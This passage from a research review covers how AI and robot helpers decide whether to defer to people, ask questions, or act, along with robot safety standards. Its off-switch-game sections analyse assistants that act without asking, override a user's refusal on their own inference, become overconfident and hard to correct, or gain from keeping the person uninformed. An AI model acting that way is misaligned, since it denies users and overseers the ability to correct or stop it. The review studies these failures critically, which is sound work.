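| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
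| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to her, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The person makes the same decisions as before, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. However, when she has version 2.0, the assistant runs legacy code that she would have refused if she had known what it was.

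The assistant gives up its independence in this example if it can say which kind of code it has. She would then approve only the matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best pair of policies in which it always waits. (This assumes that she believes the message, which the warehouse operator had no reason to do at first.)

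The results are harder to predict between complete ignorance and complete communication. Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one of its two types of code without asking, and the average rises from 1 to 1.33.

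Giving the helper less information can also make it wait less. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same paper, describes a helper that offers to fix bugs for either a novice or an expert. Fixing them always helps a novice, but it helps an expert only if there are many bugs. A helper that can tell "few", "some" and "many" apart asks first unless there are many. One that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few, and otherwise goes ahead, sometimes against the expert's interests. So a designer can't make a helper more deferential just by removing its sensors.

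### Why an extra message can reduce deference

A little communication can have the same effect. Suppose a program is about to install an update. Only the program knows which of three updates it is, and only the person knows which of four computers she has. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what installing the update is worth in each case.

| Her computer | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
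|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| C | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| D | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the program can't send messages, its best policy is always to wait. She then approves only on computer D, which gives an average of 30/12 = 2.5. Installing update 3 without asking would lower the average to 2.46.

Now suppose the program has a red light and a green light. If it still waits every time, two of the three updates must share a colour, and the best average is 3.25. It can raise the average to 3.29 by showing red for update 1, showing green for update 2, and installing update 3 without asking. This keeps the lights for the two updates where a mistake lowers the payoff by 10, and the program acts alone on the one where a mistake lowers it by only 1. With a third light, it would go back to always waiting and average 3.46.

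The table rescales an example by Garber and colleagues and changes the value for update 3 on computer C from 1 to 1.5. With a value of 1, always waiting is exactly as good as installing update 3 without asking, so the published example doesn't quite prove their claim. Any value slightly above 1 fixes this.

If update 3 is far more common than the others, and the stakes for the others rise to match, the same arithmetic holds, and one extra light takes the program from always waiting to almost never waiting. Restricting what the person can tell the helper can also make it wait less. A helper with only a few fixed messages, such as an approval box with two warning levels, is closer to the example with the lights than a helper that can write a sentence.

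### How far the results apply

These helpers follow the best possible pair of policies, which real people and machines will rarely find. Even the off-switch version, which is easier to solve than the general game, is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

People may also not draw the conclusions that the theory assumes they will. In the file example, a perfectly rational person would realize that the assistant asks only about modern code. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead, so they also study a person who infers nothing from being asked. The problem remains in the file example, because this person would make the same decisions as the rational one, so the assistant would still run legacy code without asking.

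A person like this can even give the helper a reason to keep her uninformed. Suppose three situations are equally likely. An action is worth +1 in the first and −4 in the third. In the second it is worth +2 or −3, with equal probability, depending on a fact that only the helper can see. The helper sees this fact in every situation, but it affects the action's value only in the second.

If she can tell all three situations apart, she approves only in the first, because the second is worth −0.5 on average, and the overall average is 0.33. If she can recognize only the third, she approves in both of the others, and the helper switches itself off whenever the hidden fact is bad, which raises the average to 0.5. The helper therefore does better if she can't tell the first two situations apart.

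Maximizing her payoff may also differ from doing what she wants. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff table may not represent everything a person cares about. She might prefer to decide for herself which programs run on her computer, but the payoffs in the file example don't include that preference. The models also assume that the two interact only once and that her decision takes no time or trouble. In the off-switch example, waiting gained 3, so the robot would stop waiting if the time and trouble of her decision reduced the payoff by more than 3.

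In both versions of the off-switch game, a helper that waits for the person's decision always obeys it, so neither version includes a helper that hears "stop" and carries on. "Disabling the switch" only means acting before the person can decide, which covers both sabotage and ordinary independence.

Suppose the file assistant could run code after the user refuses. It has legacy code and asks to run it, and she says no. The assistant infers from her refusal that she has version 1.0, on which legacy code is worth +3. An assistant that only maximizes her payoff would then run the code because she said no. She refused only because she feared the code was modern, and the assistant knows it isn't.

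That reasoning is correct only if the assistant has identified the code correctly. Suppose 5% of the code it identifies as legacy is actually modern, and a crash is worth −100 instead of −5. Overriding her refusal is then worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15 on average. But an assistant that assumes it never misidentifies code still calculates +3 and overrides her.

The original off-switch game has the same weakness. Suppose a robot is wrong 10% of the time but estimates that it is wrong only 1% of the time, and the person is wrong 5% of the time. The robot should wait under the earlier rule, because she is less likely to be wrong. But it estimates that she is five times as likely to be wrong as it is, so it acts without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Sharing her aim would not change that, nor would reasoning better from the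 same false estimate.

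## What can a helper do when it is unsure what the person wants?

A helper that knows it is unsure has more options than acting or doing nothing. Suppose a kitchen robot thinks that a woman making coffee probably wants a cup but may prefer to get it herself. It can ask her, tell her where the clean cups are, or clear the worktop, which is useful whether she is making coffee or toast. Asking takes up her attention, advice works only if she follows it, and clearing the worktop may not help with what she is doing.

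### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$, $B$ and $C$ mean the same as in the rule for stepping in: the probability that she wants the help, the benefit of wanted help and the cost of unwanted help. Suppose the helper can also ask, at a cost of $k$ for the interruption, and that she answers truthfully. It then helps only when she wants it to, so the choices are worth:

| Choice | Average value |
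|---|---|
| Stay out | $0$ |
| Step in without asking | $pB-(1-p)C$ |
| Ask first | $pB-k$ |

Asking is better than staying out if $pB > k$. It is better than stepping in if $(1-p)C > k$, because the question prevents the unwanted help. Together these give

$$\frac{k}{B} < p < 1-\frac{k}{C}$$

With $B$ = 10, $C$ = 40 and $k$ = 2, asking is the best choice between 0.2 and 0.95. At $p$ = 0.8, where stepping in and staying out are both worth 0, asking is worth 6. If the interruption costs more, the range shrinks from both ends, and it disappears when $k$ reaches $BC/(B+C)$, which is 8 here. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

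One answer may also settle several decisions. At $p$ = 0.15, asking about a single cup is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If the answer holds for three mornings, asking is worth 3 × 1.5 − 2 = 2.5.

People don't always give the right answer, though. She may mishear the question, or say yes to be polite. If her answer is wrong with probability $e$, asking is worth

$$p(1-e)B-(1-p)eC-k$$

With $e = 0.1$, the range in which asking is best narrows to between 0.46 and 0.92. Once $e$ reaches 0.375, asking is never the best choice. If her only mistake is to refuse half of the help she wants, the range is 0.4 to 0.84.

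Wrong answers matter most when the action can't be undone, and a single "yes" may then be too little evidence to act on. With $C$ = 990 and $p$ = 0.9, asking is worth 7 if the person always answers correctly, but −3.8 if she is wrong one time in ten. In the second case, the helper should neither ask nor act.

### Why people don't ask for help

A helper could wait for the person to ask for help, but people put off asking even when they know they are stuck. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, 20 people aged 22 to 52 each assembled a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm that passed them pieces on command. The researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box on the table so that everyone would need help. Participants could say "need help" to talk to a human assistant outside the room, who couldn't see them.

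After realizing they needed help, participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for it, and four took more than three minutes. Two never asked. Two people failed to complete the puzzle, and another two finished it without the missing piece. Participants showed signs of needing help 28% of the time, although the researchers counted pauses and looking around as signs, and these may only mean that someone is thinking.

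In interviews, 13 participants said they were afraid of bothering the assistant and seven were afraid of being judged. Many expected a robot to be easier to ask because it wouldn't judge them. But no participant received help from a robot, so their answers about robots are predictions about their own behaviour. All 20 felt comfortable asking a robot for help, yet four said that a robot's help could frustrate or stress them, and these published counts are hard to reconcile.

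This reluctance strengthens the case for asking first. Suppose the person will eventually request any help she needs, but the delay causes her a loss of $d$. A question from the helper gains $pd$ on average but causes a loss of $k$, so it is worth asking only if $p > k/d$. With $k = 2$ and $d = 1$, the helper should never ask. If reluctance raises $d$ to 6, the helper should ask whenever $p$ is above one third.

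Nine participants also worried that the robot would step in too soon. Seven preferred a hint to complete help, and five of those seven wanted the robot to point at the piece instead of bringing it. The researchers recommend a light or sound to show that the robot has noticed a possible problem. A light probably interrupts less than a spoken question, which lowers $k$ and justifies an earlier signal.

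### When the robot is the one that is stuck

Robots sometimes have to ask for help themselves. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that explores difficult terrain while a remote operator supervises. If it gets stuck, the operator can mark a point for it to drive to. The software learned from 134 simulated missions to estimate how much progress the robot would make with and without the operator's help. It usually sends an alert when the estimated progress is low without help and much higher with it.

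Twenty participants, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check its labels for the objects it found. One session had no alerts, and in another, a fixed rule sent an alert whenever the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
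| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress (%) | – | 47 | 63 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts led to the most exploration and the lowest workload, and both advantages were statistically significant. Workload was highest without alerts, probably because participants had to keep watching the robot in case it got stuck, so never asking can also be a burden. Trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of the alerts didn't differ significantly.

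Some of the progress after an alert might have happened anyway. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

A household helper would find it harder to learn when to ask than the exploring robot, which can measure afterwards how much new ground it covered. A robot in a kitchen has no comparable measure of whether the woman wanted the cup. If she puts up with unwanted help without complaining, the robot could even learn to ask less.

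### Advice that the person can reject

A helper's bad advice can do little harm if the person recognizes that it is bad. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that suggests one action at a time. "Zero-shot" means the assistant has no earlier data about the person's aims or biases. It has to learn both while she works on a problem that is new to her, such as an architect's design for a new client.

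In this model, the person chooses an action, then compares it with the suggestion. If the suggestion is better by $d$, she switches to it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, the same formula as in the example with the two flags. At $\beta$ = 1, she accepts a suggestion that is 2 better than her own choice 88% of the time, for an average gain of 1.76. She accepts one that is 2 worse only 12% of the time, for an average loss of 0.24.

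An assistant that acts by itself gains 2 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. If it is right half the time, acting is worth 0 on average and advising is worth 0.76. Acting is better only when the assistant is right more than 88% of the time, because it is then less likely to be wrong than the person is. The same condition determined whether the robot should wait in the simplest version of the off-switch game.

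A person's response to a suggestion is evidence about what she wants, but a rejection can be misleading. In one of De Peuter and Kaski's tests, a simulated person plans a day trip by choosing from 100 places to visit. About half of the simulated people refuse to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. If one of them rejects a museum because it is too far away, an assistant that doesn't allow for this bias could conclude that she dislikes museums. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant therefore estimates her biases as well as her preferences.

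Assistants that only gave advice produced significantly better trips than the automated alternatives once the person had made at least 18 decisions. An assistant that could also change the trip directly was ahead after 8 decisions, partly because it could add a distant place that the person would have refused to consider. Letting it make changes directly is also less safe because, as De Peuter and Kaski point out, the person can't interrupt it if it makes a bad change.

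The other test was a stock management task with three products and 50 rounds of decisions. The simulated people tended to overestimate or underestimate demand.

| Assistance | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watch first, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but sometimes hand back control | 163.1 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the person's aims | 187.6 |

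Over the full stock task, advice alone did significantly better than advice combined with automation, contrary to the claim in the abstract. But advice alone required the person to make all 50 decisions. When she made between 19 and 49, the combination did best. The choice therefore depends on how much her time is worth, which the experiments don't measure.

The simulated people also followed the same decision model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test the assistant with a wrong model of the person, although no model of a real person will be exactly right. They also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken that person's control.

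### When good advice makes things worse

A suggestion that would be right for an expert can be wrong for the person who receives it. Suppose a man who is relearning to cook can either heat a ready meal, worth 0.5, or start a recipe. The recipe has one difficult step and is worth +1 if he gets that step right and −1 if he gets it wrong. Without help, he would guess at that step and average 0, so he heats the ready meal.

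The best possible plan is to start the recipe and do the difficult step correctly, so an assistant that knows how to cook recommends both. Suppose he follows each recommendation with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise does what he would have done alone. On average, the result is worth

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.5+\alpha\times\alpha=\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2$$

The first term covers the times he ignores the recommendation to start and heats the ready meal. The second covers the times he starts the recipe. The recipe is then worth $\alpha$ on average, because he gets the difficult step right whenever he follows the advice and averages 0 when he guesses. If he follows 80% of recommendations, the total is 0.74. If he follows 25%, it is 0.44, which is less than the 0.5 he gets without advice. The advice leaves him worse off whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and one half, because he follows the advice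 to start the recipe and then too often ignores the advice on the difficult step.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) is the source of the values and the formula, which it presents as an abstract choice between left and right. In their solution, the assistant plans for what the person will do, including the times he ignores the advice. In the kitchen, it should recommend the ready meal unless $\alpha$ is above one half. They prove that an assistant with a correct model of the person never leaves him worse off on average than he would be alone.

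The assistant can estimate $\alpha$, the probability that the person acts on its recommendation rather than doing what he would have done anyway, from his actions. It has to allow for the chance that he would have taken the recommended action without being told. Suppose that chance is 20%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, he takes the action with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Seeing him take it once therefore roughly doubles the odds that $\alpha$ is 0.5 rather than 0.1.

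Dieckow and Murena tested the method with simulated users crossing a grid with landmarks that attracted or repelled them. When users followed at most 30% of suggestions, an assistant that learned about them did significantly better than one that recommended the best route for a perfect user. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would follow its advice. In another test, users became less willing to follow advice over time, and the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments.

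Dieckow and Murena's example is consistent with De Peuter and Kaski's results because the two papers simulate people differently. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated people judge each suggestion by where they think it will lead, so someone who expected to fail at the difficult step would probably refuse to start. The man in Dieckow and Murena's kitchen example follows a fixed share of suggestions, whether good or bad. Neither paper tested how real people respond.

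### Widening the person's options

A helper can also assist without guessing the goal, by increasing the number of things the person can do. Researchers measure this with *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is the person's sequence of actions and $S'$ is the state that follows. $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about $S'$. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so it doesn't depend on how she actually chooses them.

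If every action has a definite result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. Someone locked in a room with nothing to do has 0 bits of empowerment. If she can reach two rooms she has 1 bit, and if she can reach eight she has 3. A lift that takes her to a random floor whichever button she presses gives her 0 bits, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up.

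*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of this idea for assistance. In its introductory example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two lead to the same place. Opening all four is no better than opening two well-chosen ones, because only new destinations increase her empowerment.

They compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks trapped a person on all four sides and a robot could move the blocks. The table shows how often she reached her goal in 100 trials, and how many steps she took when she did.

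| Helper | Success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100 | 2.57 |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55 | 3.30 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 50 | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100 | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100 | 1.91 |

When the list of possible goals was short and contained the right one, inference always succeeded and was much faster than empowerment. With the other lists, it failed because the robot sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then stood next to the block and waited. Because she had stopped moving, the robot received no further evidence and never corrected its mistake. A robot that maximized empowerment would have moved the block. Most real people would have complained, which would also have got the block moved, but the simulated person had no way to do so.

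Du and colleagues also tested the approach with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed 33% of the time with a copilot trained both to land and to increase empowerment, and 17% of the time with one trained only to land. Each person used both copilots, in varying order, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. Players also rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

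The copilot used a rough substitute for empowerment. It simulated ten random flights from the current position and measured how widely their end points were spread. A spacecraft blown about by gusts would score well even if the player's commands had no effect, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't reliable when random disturbances vary from place to place.

When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. As an invented example, suppose landing is worth 10 and ends the game, while hovering keeps 3 bits of empowerment for each of another 20 steps. Hovering then adds up to 60 bits, so it is the better choice if each bit is worth more than about 0.17. People often want to give up options, and a helper that only preserves options will get in their way.

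### Empowerment in larger settings

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made the approach practical in more complicated settings by using *effective empowerment*. This measures how much the person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves, not how she could behave. The helper can estimate it from observed behaviour. After each of her actions, it compares how likely a later state $s^+$ was with and without knowledge of that action:

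$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H,a^R)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}$$

The person's action is $a^H$ and the robot's is $a^R$. If she reaches the stove half the time after one action but only a quarter of the time overall, the ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. Neural networks learn to estimate this ratio, and the helper learns to choose actions that make it large over time.

The measure can miss options that someone has given up on. If she has stopped using the stairs because a box blocks them, moving the box doesn't increase her effective empowerment until she tries the stairs again.

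The 2024 method was tested in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players played the role of the person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Helper | Separate work areas | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
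| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random actions | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new helper did best in all three kitchens, but the other methods were weak. Random actions did better than Du and colleagues' method in every kitchen, and far better than reward inference in the cramped room. Random actions are the fairer comparison, and the new helper beat them by between 21% and 40%.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. One condition is that her possible aims are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real people want only a small fraction of those things, so the proof gives little assurance that a particular person will get what she wants. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximized the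 family's options might discourage them from having the child, even though they have decided they want one.

### Help for one person at another's expense

In these experiments the helper had only one person to consider. A helper that clears a corridor by pushing boxes into a side room gives its user more options, but it may trap someone who works in that room. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned to increase the user's effective empowerment, and its reward didn't include the bystander.

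The harm is measured as the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus her empowerment with this assistant. A positive result means the assistant has disempowered her. This happened in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trained to maximize. Even a tiny loss counts, so the percentages show how often she lost empowerment but not how much she lost.

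A bystander can lose empowerment even if she still gets where she wants to go. Suppose she can reach the exit only when the assistant happens to move a box. The exit is still reachable, but whether she reaches it no longer depends on what she does. A measure based only on which places remain reachable would not detect this loss.

Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant's actions that benefit the user but harm her are frequent enough for her total loss to exceed her gains from its other actions. This is close to simple arithmetic, but it explains why the grid's layout alone doesn't determine whether she is disempowered. In the same grid, the rate of disempowerment varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. The simulated bystander never adapted, but a real one might push the boxes back or complain.

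Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective doesn't necessarily protect her. Suppose each person has 3 bits of empowerment, and moving a box would give the user 2 more and take 1.5 from the bystander. The total would rise from 6 to 6.5, so an assistant that maximized the sum would move the box.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives more weight to people with less power:

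$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and a higher $\xi$ makes the total more sensitive to inequality. With $\xi$ = 1, moving the box lowers the total from 2 to 1.38 because the bystander's loss outweighs the user's gain, so the assistant should leave the box where it is.

They also replace empowerment as the measure of each person's power, because it doesn't account for people's goals or their limited ability to pursue them. Suppose a person can press only one of eight unlabelled buttons, each of which opens the door to a different room. She has 3 bits of empowerment because each button has a different result. But she doesn't know which button opens which door, so she has only a one in eight chance of reaching the room she wants.

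Heitzig and Potham instead start from $C_g$, the probability that she would achieve goal $g$ if she had it, with a reduction for delay. They define her power as

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

and suggest $\zeta$ = 2, so that a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. If staying where she is counts as a ninth goal and the delay is negligible, her power is $\log_2(1+8/64)$, or about 0.17 bits. With labels on the buttons it rises to $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17. A helper that used this measure would have a reason to tell her what the buttons do, while one that maximized ordinary empowerment would gain nothing by telling her.

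The robot still needs a good model of how people with a given goal behave and of what their actions can achieve. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments. Its working hypothesis is that a robot can be both safe and useful without forming any belief about what a person currently wants. Du and colleagues' results suggest that such a robot would be slower, since a simulated person needed nearly twice as many steps with their empowerment helper as with a helper that inferred her goal from a short, correct list.

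## What protects people when the inference is wrong?

A robot can drive over a person's foot even if it forms no belief about what she wants. Preventing this requires safeguards that work whether or not the robot has understood her, based on simpler facts such as how far away she is and how fast the robot is moving.

Most of these safeguards come from factories where robot arms and people share a workspace. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, lists three arrangements. In *hand-guided control*, the person steers the arm herself. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows as she approaches and stops before it can reach her. In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch her, but not hard enough to injure her.

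### How much distance is enough?

A robot can't stop at the moment its sensors detect someone. While it reacts and brakes, she keeps walking and it keeps moving. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, therefore sets a *protective separation distance*:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first term is how far the person walks at speed $v_h$ while the robot reacts ($T_r$) and stops ($T_s$). The second term is how far the robot travels at speed $v_r$ before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines $C$ as the distance a part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's walking speed, $v_h$ is set to 1.6 metres per second.

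Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake evenly to a standstill. In those 0.7 seconds the person walks 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres. The robot travels 0.20 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, so the two close a gap of 1.57 metres. If the last three terms of the formula add up to 0.20 metres, the protective distance is 1.77 metres. The table repeats the calculation for lower speeds with the same brakes. (All the numbers are invented, apart from the walking speed.)

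| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot travels | Allowances | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 1.77 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.16 m | 0.20 m | 1.08 m |
| Barely moving | 0.32 m | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.52 m |

Halving the robot's speed cuts the distance by 0.69 metres, and more than half of that reduction is because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops.

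*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to a real robot arm, the UR10e, and gets only 0.236 metres, leaving out $C$ and $Z_d$. The arithmetic is right, but the braking distance of 5 centimetres is inconsistent with the speed of 5 m/s and stopping time of 0.1 seconds. An arm that brakes at a constant rate from that speed in that time travels 25 centimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres. The reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers only two cycles of the robot's controller, so a slower sensor would increase the distance further.

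The formula doesn't depend on predicting where the person is going, because it assumes that she is walking straight towards the robot. But if she runs at 3 m/s towards the robot in the first row, the required distance is 2.75 metres, and a robot that starts braking at 1.77 metres may still be moving when she reaches it.

Designers often divide the floor into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a green zone where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow one where it slows down and a red one where it stops.

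### When contact is part of the job

According to the last row of the table, a household robot with those brakes can't move once the person is within 0.52 metres. It therefore can't hand someone a cup from half a metre away, so the handover needs a limit on force instead.

The limit treats the body as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a maximum contact force becomes a maximum energy, and the energy a maximum speed. If $F$ is the largest force that a part of the body can safely take and $k$ is its stiffness, the spring can absorb an energy of $F^2/2k$. The collision must not deliver more than this, which gives

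$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and of that part of the body. As an invented example, let $F$ be 140 newtons, $k$ 25,000 newtons per metre and $m_h$ 40 kilograms. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may then move at 0.31 m/s. If a heavy load raises its mass to 40 kilograms, the limit falls to 0.20 m/s.

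This calculation covers a brief knock that pushes the person away. IBF Solutions distinguishes such a knock from contact that clamps a hand or arm against something, where the person can't move away and the robot's motors may keep pressing. The calculation also assumes a blunt surface. A robot carrying a kitchen knife can injure someone with much less force, so it has to stay away from people or not pick up the knife.

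### The price of stopping

A robot that halts whenever someone approaches can give little help to a person who works close to it. If she spends 45 minutes of every hour inside its stopping distance, the robot has at most 15 minutes an hour to help her, however well it infers what she needs.

Making the protected area smaller doesn't simply solve this, because a smaller area requires a slower robot or harder braking. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe a way to find the best compromise in a factory. A camera records where people walk over several shifts. Software replays their paths against each possible size of protected area, counts the stops and chooses the size with the lowest value of

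$$c_s\lambda + c_p\left(1-\frac{v}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is how often the robot would stop, $v$ is the highest speed the area allows, and $v_{\text{nom}}$ is the robot's normal speed. The factors $c_s$ and $c_p$ convert stops and slow running into lost time.

Take the first two rows of the earlier table and suppose that each stop loses 20 seconds. In a quiet aisle, passers-by stop the fast robot 30 times an hour and the slow one 5 times. The fast robot loses 600 seconds. The slow one loses 100 seconds to stops and 1,800 to running at half speed, so the larger area is better. In a busy aisle with 130 and 20 stops an hour, the fast robot loses 2,600 seconds and the slow one 2,200, so the smaller area is better. (The numbers are again invented.)

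Bajrami and colleagues tried the method in two working factory cells. In one, the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across both cells. Confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing the full data, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from fewer stops. The replay also assumes people would walk the same way around a different protected area.

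Their software infers whether each person is working at the cell or just passing by. It only proposes a setting, which a safety engineer reviews before anyone changes the robot. If the software misjudges what someone is doing, the proposal gets worse, but the laser scanner that stops the robot works as before. The factories required this separation before they allowed the camera in. A household helper could be divided the same way, with one program guessing what the person wants and a separate system limiting speed and distance whatever the guess is.

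A modest gain may not persuade companies to adjust their robots. In a survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of German firms that install robot systems said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use new data to reassess a robot cell already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues couldn't find a third company willing to test their method, partly because any change to an approved safety design requires a new risk assessment.

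### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can be the worst option for a wheelchair in the middle of a road, although it is a good default for a robot arm bolted to the floor. Suppose a user crossing an 8-metre road at 5 km/h is halfway over when a car appears 60 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h. She will reach the kerb in 2.9 seconds, and the car will reach her path in 4.3 seconds. If the chair misclassifies a puddle as an obstacle and stops for 2 seconds, she will need 4.9 seconds to reach the kerb and will still be in the road when the car arrives, unless the driver brakes.

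An accident in Lodi, California, in August 2020 illustrates the danger, although no safety system caused it. A man's wheelchair got stuck on a railway crossing. A police officer pulled him from the wheelchair as a train arrived, but the train injured his leg.

Stopping a robot arm can also cause harm. If an arm locks its joints while it is pressing someone's hand against a table, the hand stays trapped. If it cuts the power to its gripper, it may drop a pan of hot water. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger a protective movement, such as releasing the hand. It also requires that a machine not drop what it is holding when the power fails.

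The regulation's general rules on stop controls don't apply to the travelling function of mobile machines. Instead, the driver must be able to slow down and stop. For driverless machines, a remote supervisor may stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. A wheelchair similarly needs to be able to either stop or move to safety. It can stop on a pavement, but on a crossing it should usually slow down and keep going to the kerb, unless someone is in its way.

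The chair then has to infer that it is on a crossing, so even a safe stop depends partly on interpretation. But a mistake about a kerb or a road marking is easier to test for in advance than a mistake about what someone wants.

### An override that always wins

The Machinery Regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

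These rules don't allow the calculation that made the idealized file assistant override its user's refusal. A machine that estimates a 99% chance that the person pressed the button by mistake still has to stop. The safest design connects the button to a circuit that the inference software can't change. Under the regulation, machines that learn also may not change their own safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, or act outside their defined task and area of movement.

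A wheelchair user also needs to be able to override a stop and keep moving, for example when her chair has halted in the road for a puddle. But if the chair always obeys her, she can drive into a pedestrian she hasn't seen, and no fixed rule protects both of them in every case. One compromise is to let her override an obstacle stop only at very low speed. A chair and user weighing 200 kilograms have about 193 joules of kinetic energy at 5 km/h and 4 joules at 0.2 m/s. The lower speed greatly reduces the force of a collision, although the motors could still press someone against a wall. But an override that slow is little help on a road, where she would need 20 seconds to cover the last 4 metres.

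The user also has to be able to operate the override. A stop button on the armrest is useless to someone who steers with her head. She needs a stop control that she can work with the movements she has and that involuntary movements won't constantly trigger.

### Actions the person can undo

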